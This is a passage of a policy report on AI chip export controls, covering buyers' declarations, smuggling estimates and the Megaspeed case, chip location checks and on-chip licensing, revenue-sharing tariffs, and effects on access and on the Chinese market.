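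For closer supervision, some licences could require the exporter or buyer to inspect the computer's logs, or the buyer to accept short-notice visits or remote electronic monitoring. In 1998, Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered all this the exporter's responsibility. The promises had become stricter than anything the government was prepared to enforce, whereas the weather centre in New Delhi had American security on site.

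### How far AI chips resemble these cases

AI chips pose the same basic problem as the supercomputers. They are general-purpose, so an inspector who finds one in the right building still doesn't know what it is computing, and the buyer's government can keep the inspector out. The argument over the meaning of "peaceful" would probably recur with "responsible", which is even vaguer.

AI chips would be harder to guard than the weather computer in one respect, because most users of a data centre connect over a network. Scientists who wanted to use the weather computer without permission had to get past the people who controlled access to a single machine. The hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Washington has licensed for China would fill a far smaller number of buildings, so a guard at each site is conceivable, but the guards wouldn't see the remote users.

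Stolen AI models would also leave less trace than stolen nuclear material. Plutonium is a physical substance, so an auditor can compare what a reactor should have produced with what is in storage. But Canada's nuclear regulator warned in 1972 that a diversion could pass as scrap or processing losses, according to Schneider. When someone copies a model's weights, nothing goes missing. India's test was also easy for the world to detect, while a company could misuse a model for years before anyone noticed.

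Other differences make conditions on AI chips more promising. India could build a useful substitute for a Cray from ordinary parts in about three years, but Chinese developers have had much more money and time and still have no full replacement for Nvidia's chips. A buyer that dislikes the terms therefore has fewer alternatives.

CIRUS was also useful to India for half a century, whereas AI chips soon go out of date. Each new purchase gives the supplier another chance to ask how the buyer used its previous chips. But India's break with Cray is a warning against relying too heavily on these checks, because a buyer that expects repeated disputes has a reason to invest in a supplier of its own.

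### What a declaration is still good for

Supporters of declarations can reply that they are useful once something has gone wrong, whether or not they predict behaviour. A buyer that has signed a specific undertaking can't plausibly say it was unaware of the limits, and a false statement in the application voids the licence even if the chips caused no harm. Similarly, the heavy-water contract gave the United States a basis for its written warning in 1970, even though India rejected the American interpretation of the contract.

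Declarations also leave records. US rules require companies to keep export records for five years, so investigators who learn that a cluster was misused can find out who bought it, what the buyer said it was for and which customers the buyer expected to serve. Officials can also use these records to justify revoking a licence or refusing the next one.

Checks on companies have little effect unless the government acts on the results. From 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department put 53 companies on a watch list after unfavourable checks. The list was secret, and the companies on it could still obtain licences after closer scrutiny. A senior official told GAO that an unfavourable check was merely the opinion of two individuals. A company that expected this response had little reason to fear an unfavourable check.

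It is also hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, such as one to "use the chips responsibly". A promise to rent them only to customers on an attached list is easier to check, because one invoice to anyone else would prove a breach. Safety promises can be just as specific. A developer could promise to give a named testing institute access to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at least 60 days before release. If it released such a model only 20 days after giving access, officials could prove the breach from the dates alone, without having to agree on whether the model was dangerous.

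## Can anyone check where chips are and what they do?

Even a precise promise is useful only if someone can check whether the buyer kept it. For AI chips, that may mean finding out where a chip is, who is using it and what it is computing, each harder to establish than the last. An inspector can visit a chip, but its user may be in another country, renting it through an obscure company. Someone outside the building can detect the computation only through its heat and electricity use.

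Proving that a Malaysian data centre still has all its chips would rule out smuggling, but a developer in Shanghai could be renting them remotely. Even knowing the developer's name would not reveal whether it was training a medical model or a hacking tool.

### Visiting the data centre

The simplest check is to send an inspector to count the chips. Ansari, whose 2026 study rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware, considers physical inspection usable now. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a tenth of a site's chips are missing, looking for 30 chosen at random will reveal at least one missing chip 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector must look for about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that any are missing.

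Getting inside is the harder part, because an inspector has to know the site exists and needs the consent of the owner and usually of the host government. The inspector must also return, because chips can move the day after a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would do much of this work for the United States. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress calls the agency "chronically underfunded and understaffed".

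Nvidia also checks customers' sites after delivery, but it risks losing sales if it finds something wrong.

Tips from insiders could make up for some of the missing visits. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. An employee whose evidence led to a $100 million fine could receive at least $10 million. These rewards would deter smuggling by making detection more likely, but the House still has to pass the bill.

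### How many chips reach China illegally

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips had been smuggled into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him placing the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips.

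Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along trade routes in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The sponsor of the whistleblower bill cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

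The table converts the dollar figures at $25,000 per H100, the price implied by Burga's figures. The conversion is rough because some of the money went to other chips or the rest of the server.

| Figure | What it counts | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 million | Chips that C4ADS identified on regional trade routes | 500 |
| More than $800 million | Reported deals by eight smuggling networks | More than 32,000 |
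| 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for all smuggling | 660,000 (central estimate) |

Epoch AI's central estimate is more than a thousand times the amount that C4ADS identified. Both numbers could be right, because trade records show only what someone declared and investigators hear about only some of the smuggling networks. But Epoch AI's interval is wide enough to change the assessment of the export controls. If all the smuggled chips were still running, they would make up between 6 and 35 per cent of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's AI compute in 2026.

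### Who has been charged

US prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. They also said that penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the statement.

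In a case made public in November 2025, the Justice Department charged four people in Florida with exporting Nvidia chips to China. The alleged conduct began in September 2023 and continued for more than two years. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Prosecutors still have to prove the accusations in both cases.

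Singapore charged four individuals and companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences including fraud in buying servers. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes alone. Its police can act if a buyer lies about where a server is going, but not just because the server is sent to China in breach of US rules.

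### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, shows that questions about where chips are can go unresolved for a long time. C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, enough to buy about 184,000 H100s at $25,000 each. US authorities suspect that some of its chips went to China but have announced no charges against the company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

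BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore's police and customs began their own in February 2025, but learned of the American one only on 24 June, when BIS agents came to inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang. The US Justice Department then took over the American case as a criminal investigation.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's general counsel made this decision after some inspections of shipments were blocked. But a few weeks before the hearing, he had said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. The two statements are compatible only if the blocked inspections concerned chips that were not yet installed, or if Nvidia got access later.

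Singapore's police need records from abroad to find out whether servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia then went somewhere else. They say that Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, gave "limited cooperation", and that US authorities gave little help despite repeated requests. In February 2026 the police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the suspected false declarations, but they warned her for understating her role in Megaspeed. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that she left the company in August 2025. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

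Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the request of the FBI. They found server racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked, and no GPUs, according to an unnamed Indonesian official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. No other public source supports this claim. Shipping records indicate that the chips reached Indonesia, though the empty racks are not evidence of where they went next. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the subsidiary imported H100s and other Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, partly from the server maker Giga Computing.

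BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A US official said the six were linked to Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes a senator's complaint about how long the listing took. One of the six companies, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports Alibaba's reply that Apex never diverted restricted chips. The loan links the companies financially but is not evidence of smuggling.

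Observers also disagree about how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, the former US official, pointed out that BIS had left out a designation that extends the list's restrictions to more foreign-made products, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the listing should still cut Megaspeed off from them.

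The case involves two separate suspicions, that the chips went to China and that Chinese companies used them in data centres abroad. A perfect record of every chip's location would settle the first, but it wouldn't show who was using the chips. Until November 2026, BIS's own statements had also given companies reason to think that renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was legal.

### Measuring distance with a signal

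A chip can supply evidence of its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

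maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, since its owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the owner could have delayed it.

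For example, if a server in Singapore gets a reply in 6 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Malaysia, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would extend the limit to 900 kilometres, which still excludes Hainan. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is under 200 kilometres from China, so ruling out China for a chip there would require a nearby server and a reply in little more than a millisecond.

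Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the circle around each server. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. H100s already have secure hardware that could sign the replies. The check reveals only an area tens to hundreds of miles across and doesn't expose the owner's data.

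The easiest way to defeat the check is to take a chip offline. Burga answers that BIS can treat a chip's failure to reply as a warning and concentrate on those chips. The warning is less useful the more often chips go offline for innocent reasons. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips were switched off or broken in a given month, officials would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. They could start with whole clusters that went offline together. Faking a location is much harder than taking a chip offline, and Burga thinks only a state-backed group could do it for thousands of chips.

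### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA (2026) describes mainly as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia publishes the program's code so that customers can check what it sends. The customer can then see which chips it has, how hard they are working, whether any are overheating and whether anyone has altered their firmware, the software built into the hardware. Fleet Intelligence can also estimate a chip's location, partly from network delays.

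Use of NVIDIA's monitoring software was voluntary at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These customers will be able to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

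The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. That is less than 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia makes in a year, based on Epoch AI's figures. The new requirement will raise the share, but the announcement does not extend it to companies that buy chips for their own use. The requirement also relies on Nvidia's influence over its customers, which is weakest several sales down the chain, where Huang says smuggling happens.

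### The Chip Security Act

Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to prevent diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Negotiators agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final package, which both chambers still have to pass.

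Location tracking would provide stronger evidence than inventory monitoring, because a signed reply from a chip does not depend on the owner's honesty, while an inventory could be little more than a list that the owner updates. If the final text accepts either, the Commerce Department will decide how strict the requirement is when it writes the regulations, and Nvidia could argue that Fleet Intelligence already meets it.

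### Finding out who is using a chip

Neither a location check nor an inventory identifies the user. A signed reply shows that a particular chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is working for a Malaysian bank or a Chinese laboratory. Cloud companies can provide some of this information by checking their customers, but they have to rely on records that the customers help to create.

When owners use their own chips, there is no cloud company to monitor that use, so officials have to rely on inspections, informants or the hardware itself.

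### Licences and meters on the chip

Revoking an export licence does not switch off a chip, so several researchers have proposed chips that would need a licence to keep running. A regulator would issue a digitally signed file that allowed a certain amount of use. The chip would check the signature, track its use, and slow down or stop when the allowance ran out. In offline licensing, a version proposed by RAND researchers, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a smuggled cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features on its processors in a similar way.

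An owner would want to remove such a lock, so one design by Petrie spreads it across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The allowance could be measured in operations instead of days. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, so a regulator that allowed that much for each of 1,000 chips would permit about 10²⁴ FLOP in total. But a count from each chip does not show which chips worked together. A hundred thousand chips with a modest count each could have trained one very large model or served many small customers.

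Petrie and colleagues tried to solve this in 2025 with "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. It could add up the operations in a training run without counting any twice, and keep records of the data and methods the developer used. If someone broke the seal, it would erase its secret keys or disable the chip permanently. The guarantees are flexible because the regulator could change the rules later.

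With this design, a licence could depend on an audit. Inspectors would examine a developer's security and its plans for the next training run, then sign a licence for that run if they were satisfied. Petrie and colleagues suggest that some licences could need the approval of several governments. People would assess the developer's conduct before the chip received its next allowance, so the chip would not have to.

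Other researchers have looked for ways to verify a training run after it ends. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats only that part of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the results. If they match, the developer's account of those intervals is probably true. Nobody has yet shown that the method is secure against a developer determined to cheat.

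### Which methods are ready

In April 2026, Ansari sorted these methods into four groups: usable now, near-term (needs engineering but no basic research), needs research, and speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature.

| What officials want to know or control | Method | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Inspections, analysis of trade data | Usable now |
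| | Signal delay, register of chips | Near-term |
| | Tamper-resistant location hardware | Needs research |
| Who is using it | Customer checks | Near-term |
| What it is computing | Power use, as a rough guide | Usable now |
| | Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the customer cooperates |
| | Meters on the chip, FlexHEG, repeated training | Needs research |
| Whether it may run | Closing a cloud customer's account | Usable now |
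| | Time-limited licences on the chip | Needs research |
| | Joint approval of a training run by several parties | Speculative |

The methods that are ready mostly depend on someone's cooperation. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. The rating for signal delay may already be out of date, because Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available a month later.

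On-chip meters are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. That adds up to at least five and a half years. If algorithms keep improving 2.7-fold a year, by then a developer could match today's 10²⁶-FLOP run with about 140 H100s, many of them old chips without meters. The meters would still cover the largest new training runs, which need the newest hardware.

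### Why the hardware cannot recognise a dangerous model

A chip multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whatever the numbers stand for. Two developers could each use 10²⁵ FLOP on the same number of chips, one to train a model that finds software flaws for defenders and the other to train one that finds them for attackers. A meter that counts operations would show the same total for both. The training data might not reveal the difference either, because both models would learn from examples of flawed software. How dangerous each model is depends partly on who gets access to it and which requests it refuses.

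Secure hardware could help in a more limited way, by proving that a developer ran a particular safety test on a particular model and got a certain result, without revealing the model's weights. A regulator could then require the test before renewing a licence. That would expose a developer who lied about the result, but it would not show whether the test was any good. A model could pass a test for biological weapons knowledge yet be very good at breaking into computers, so people would still have to decide which dangers to test for.

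### Looser limits for more secure chips

Chipmakers have little reason to add security features if their customers do not want them. Burga proposes giving them a reason through conditional export controls, which would set looser limits for chips that are harder to smuggle or misuse. The limits would depend on what the chip allows, and the buyer would not have to promise anything extra.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company in most countries import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga expected smugglers to exploit this by setting up shell companies, which can cost as little as a few thousand dollars each. In countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, he would have cut the limit to about 200 chips. Companies there could still have imported the full 1,700 if BIS had certified the chip model as highly secure.

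A smuggler who wanted 32,500 H100s in one year, enough for a 10²⁶-FLOP run, would have needed 20 shell companies under the original limit and 163 under the lower one. With certified chips, 20 would again have been enough, but the chips would either have reported their location or worked badly in the wrong country.

The chipmaker would have to prove that its security features worked, for instance by paying outside experts to attack them. BIS could start certifying location checks 60 days after publishing the new rule, and features that limit a chip's performance after ten months. BIS could withdraw a certificate if someone found a way around the feature. Burga would not offer the looser limits to China or Russia, whose governments have the means to defeat such features.

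He points to a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if the sender encrypted it well enough. The large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet this standard. But encryption was a mature technology that customers already wanted, whereas the only benefit a buyer gets from a chip that reports its location is permission to buy more of them.

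BIS has since rescinded the Diffusion Rule, so the exception Burga proposed amending no longer exists. The idea would still fit the November 2026 rule, under which chips for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need a licence. BIS could approve applications faster when the chips have a location check. How much this would motivate Nvidia to add one depends on how much it needs those customers. While buyers elsewhere are waiting more than six months for chips, Nvidia can probably sell everything it makes without a redesign.

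### The objection to built-in controls

Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence without any way to disable a chip. Jacobs describes this as an attempt to head off fears of backdoors and of "kill switches" controlled by the manufacturer. Those fears are reasonable, because a hospital or bank that relies on AI chips would not want anyone else to be able to stop them, and a hacker who stole the licensing keys could shut down thousands of data centres at once. Foreign governments might also prefer a slower chip that the US government couldn't switch off.

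Supporters of built-in controls have partial answers. A location check can't shut down a chip, so the objection to kill switches doesn't apply to it. Offline licences don't need a permanent connection that a hacker could use, and if several governments shared the authority to issue them, it would be harder for any one government to misuse it. Ansari still considers the political objection to remote shutdown more serious than the technical one, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how governments would share that authority.

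Nvidia now makes some of its customers install tracking software. That makes it hard to maintain another argument that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had made, that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. The objection is still fair for tamper-proof meters and licences, which nobody has yet built into an AI chip and tested against an owner who wants to remove them.

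## Who gains power and who pays?

A government that can block chip sales can also demand something in return for allowing them, even something unrelated to how the buyer will use the chips. Since August 2025, the US government has sought a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, and Congress has considered giving American customers priority when chips are scarce.

| Measure | Stated purpose | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
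|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent of revenue from China sales, August 2025 | None set out in a regulation | None published | Overtaken by the 25 per cent tariff |
| 25 per cent tariff, January 2026 | Less dependence on imported chips | Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | In force, but Nvidia has stopped the sales that trigger it |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Shorter waits for American buyers | Would have amended the Export Control Reform Act | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |

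### A share of the revenue

In August 2025, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from China in exchange for export licences. Nvidia's licences covered the H20 chip. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, the company said officials had "expressed an expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under the licences, and it warned that a request for payment could lead to lawsuits.

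The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was plainly a tax, whatever the government called it. The Tax Policy Center also considered it an export tax in effect. Scissors further objected that if companies pay only when the government relaxes an export control, the government is accepting a security risk in return for revenue.

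### A tariff on chips passing through

In December 2025 Trump announced a similar deal for the H200, at 25 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the government collects it. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia could ship them straight to China. But the January export rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them first, so they enter the country, incur an import tariff and leave again. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that they can't here.

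The tariff's technical limits closely fit particular chips. One band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 but not the H100, whose memory is slower. A second band covers AMD's MI325X. Chips in either band are exempt if the importer will use them in an American data centre, and most other domestic uses are exempt too.

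The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) justifies the tariff by saying that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign supply. But the tariff falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, so it does little to increase US production or reduce that dependence.

The Congressional Research Service identifies three legal doubts. Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, which may not cover a tariff meant to collect a fee. The Export Control Reform Act bans fees in connection with licence applications. The constitutional ban on export taxes may also apply, since the chips would probably not enter the country except to be exported. Defenders can answer that the government collects the money on import, and that a chipmaker could avoid the tariff by manufacturing in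 the United States.

A court may never settle the matter. The companies that pay are the obvious plaintiffs, but if they won, the government could refuse them licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked only for access to its records.

The tariff would come to about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October, if customs officials valued the chips at their selling price. It would have raised about $5.5 billion if all 879,868 chips that BIS approved had sold for $25,000 each and incurred the tariff. No public evidence shows that revenue decided any application, but the tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve applications, unrelated to the buyer's conduct.

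American companies could also end up paying. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that a government review of the tariff's data-centre exemption was nearly two months late. An industry association funded by technology companies estimated that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. That estimate presumably assumes a wider tariff, because the current one excludes newer chips such as the B200. The government has shown little sign of wanting a wider tariff. The tariffs it proposed in late 2026 mostly exempt chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

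### American customers first

According to Mondaq, the GAIN AI Act would have made a chipmaker certify four things before exporting advanced chips under licence: that it had offered the chips to American customers first, that it had no backlog of American orders, that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms, and that those buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their home market.

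The fourth is a condition on use, but a purely commercial one. A licensed buyer could have run a chatbot for its own country but could not have sold it in a neighboring country in competition with an American product.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sponsored the bill with Jim Banks, said that small businesses and start-ups should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. But the bill gave priority to American customers of any size, so a large cloud company could have taken the chips before a start-up got any. The bill might also have worked as an export ban, because few sellers can honestly certify that they have no backlog when new orders take six months or more to fill.

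Opponents said the shortage was exaggerated and that the bill would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the negotiators left it out. Eastland reports that at the Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the country.

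Part of the idea survives in the January 2026 rule's protection of American orders.

### Licences as leverage

The draft rule of March 2026 would have extended this kind of bargaining to most of the world, and might have made investment in the United States a condition for the largest installations. Saif Khan, the former Biden official, told Alper and Nellis of Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion, but that its worldwide reach suggested the government wanted leverage over allies more than security. The Commerce Department's reply tends to support his reading. It said it was considering how to formalise the approach it had used in the Gulf, where both countries had agreed to invest.

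The dealings with China are better evidence, because the US government actually changed its export controls. It let H20 sales resume in July 2025 as part of a trade truce, and it also allowed H200 sales after trade talks. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that political whim was replacing careful judgement about Chinese military power, which she called "ruinous for a functioning export control regime".

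China now treats the controls as part of its deal with the United States. When BIS restricted rentals in November 2026, China's commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that the truce is due to expire in January. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures, so they could hurt industries with no connection to AI.

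There is still a reasonable case for bargaining. A promise deters misconduct only if the buyer has something to lose, and a government that has invested in American data centres and expects more chips next year has a lot to lose. Negotiation can also win rights that an ordinary sale would not. Under the March draft, buyers of up to 200,000 chips might have had to accept visits from American export officials.

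This argument is strong for inspection rights, because officials who can enter a building are more likely to catch a breach. It is much weaker for money, which does not help them find one. A US government that values a partner's billions in investment will also hesitate to revoke that partner's licences.

### Who waits

Access to AI chips was very unequal before these measures. The survey that Gomes cites found public cloud data centres with GPUs in only 30 countries, which leaves more than 160 where a company or university must buy its own chips or rent them from abroad. Money, electricity and the location of the big technology companies explain much of this inequality.

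The AI Diffusion Rule would have added a legal limit. Its basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s per country was the same for India as for Iceland. SpaceX's largest site alone now has about 22 times that much computing power.

BIS never enforced that limit, but the November 2026 rule creates a similar difference between companies in the same country. A Brazilian cloud company that wants advanced chips for São Paulo needs its supplier to get a licence. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, an American competitor in the same city does not. The American company can therefore order first, which is an advantage while chips are scarce.

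Smaller cloud companies are also less able to afford compliance, because much of the cost does not depend on size. Suppose a team to check customers, trace their owners and keep records costs $1 million a year. A company with 1,000 chips would pay $1,000 per chip each year, while one with 100,000 chips would pay $10. Nvidia's new tracking requirement adds to the burden on specialised rental companies abroad.

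The Diffusion Rule spared most university researchers by exempting small orders, but the March 2026 draft was stricter. According to Alper and Nellis, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence unless the buyer installed software that stopped the chips from working together as a cluster. Laboratories often buy 200 chips to run one large experiment, but with this software they could only have run a separate small experiment on each chip.

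American universities don't need an export licence to buy AI chips, but they compete for the same scarce supply. The publicly funded NAIRR sites described earlier have roughly one H100-class chip for every 800 at SpaceX's site. Export rules did not cause that gap, and giving American customers priority would not have closed it.

### Who decides for whom

Sastry and colleagues warn that governing AI through chips concentrates power. Companies may try to influence the regulator for their own benefit, and governments that centrally control a vital resource have often used that control to suppress dissent or made poor economic decisions with it.

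American chip rules also bind people who have no say in them. Norway's parliament, for example, did not vote on how much computing power a Norwegian data centre may sell to a Chinese hospital. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports China's complaint that Washington is interfering in its dealings with other countries. China has an obvious interest in making that complaint, but a Norwegian or Malaysian data-centre owner could fairly make it too.

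Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards. Current US rules follow them unevenly:

| Safeguard | Do current rules follow it? |
|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI | Mostly. The rental limit starts at about 760 H100s, but the licence for five countries does not depend on that threshold |
| Protect privacy | Partly. Suppliers check customers' identity and ownership, not their data |
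| Control chips in advance only where the harm would be too great to put right afterwards | Partly. Weapons programmes qualify, but collecting revenue and protecting American supply do not |
| Review thresholds at least once a year | No fixed schedule, though the rules change often |
| Give affected people legal and procedural protection | Weakly |

The last safeguard would do the most to limit abuse. Sastry and colleagues suggest public consultation, court review, independent inspectors, whistleblower protection and regular public reports, preferably written into law. But the November rule took effect while BIS was still collecting comments. The detailed Gulf terms are secret, and the public only learned which Chinese buyers had been approved because a congressional committee released the records.

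The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress advance notice, which is an improvement. But the June text would make BIS wait at least two years before changing the technical limits. Sastry and colleagues recommend yearly reviews because a limit can become too strict as well as too loose.

### Do limits send buyers to Huawei?

Nvidia's main argument against export limits is that they hand customers to Chinese chipmakers. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this argument, developers who write their programs for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia's, and Huawei can spend the added revenue on better chips.

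Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero by November 2025, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly set to ban foreign-made AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Beijing was partly responsible. In August 2025 it was telling data centres to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers, and in September it barred some technology companies from buying the H20, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell again.

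By November, Chinese officials were telling new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). It was unclear whether the order covered the whole country.

The H200 had a similar reception. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, which had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese processors for running models. Beijing was therefore admitting Nvidia's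 chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and keeping the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

This is a serious problem for Nvidia's argument, because it means Washington can't restore the company's position simply by granting licences. Nvidia could answer that American controls led Beijing to avoid depending on American chips. But Beijing had its own reasons to want a domestic supply chain, and easing the controls has not changed its mind.

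Those who favour limits reply that Chinese supply is too small to replace American chips soon, and prices and orders support this view. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Smugglers' margins and the worldwide shortage account for some of the price rise, but the companies probably wouldn't spend so much on a weaker Nvidia card if they had a good domestic alternative.

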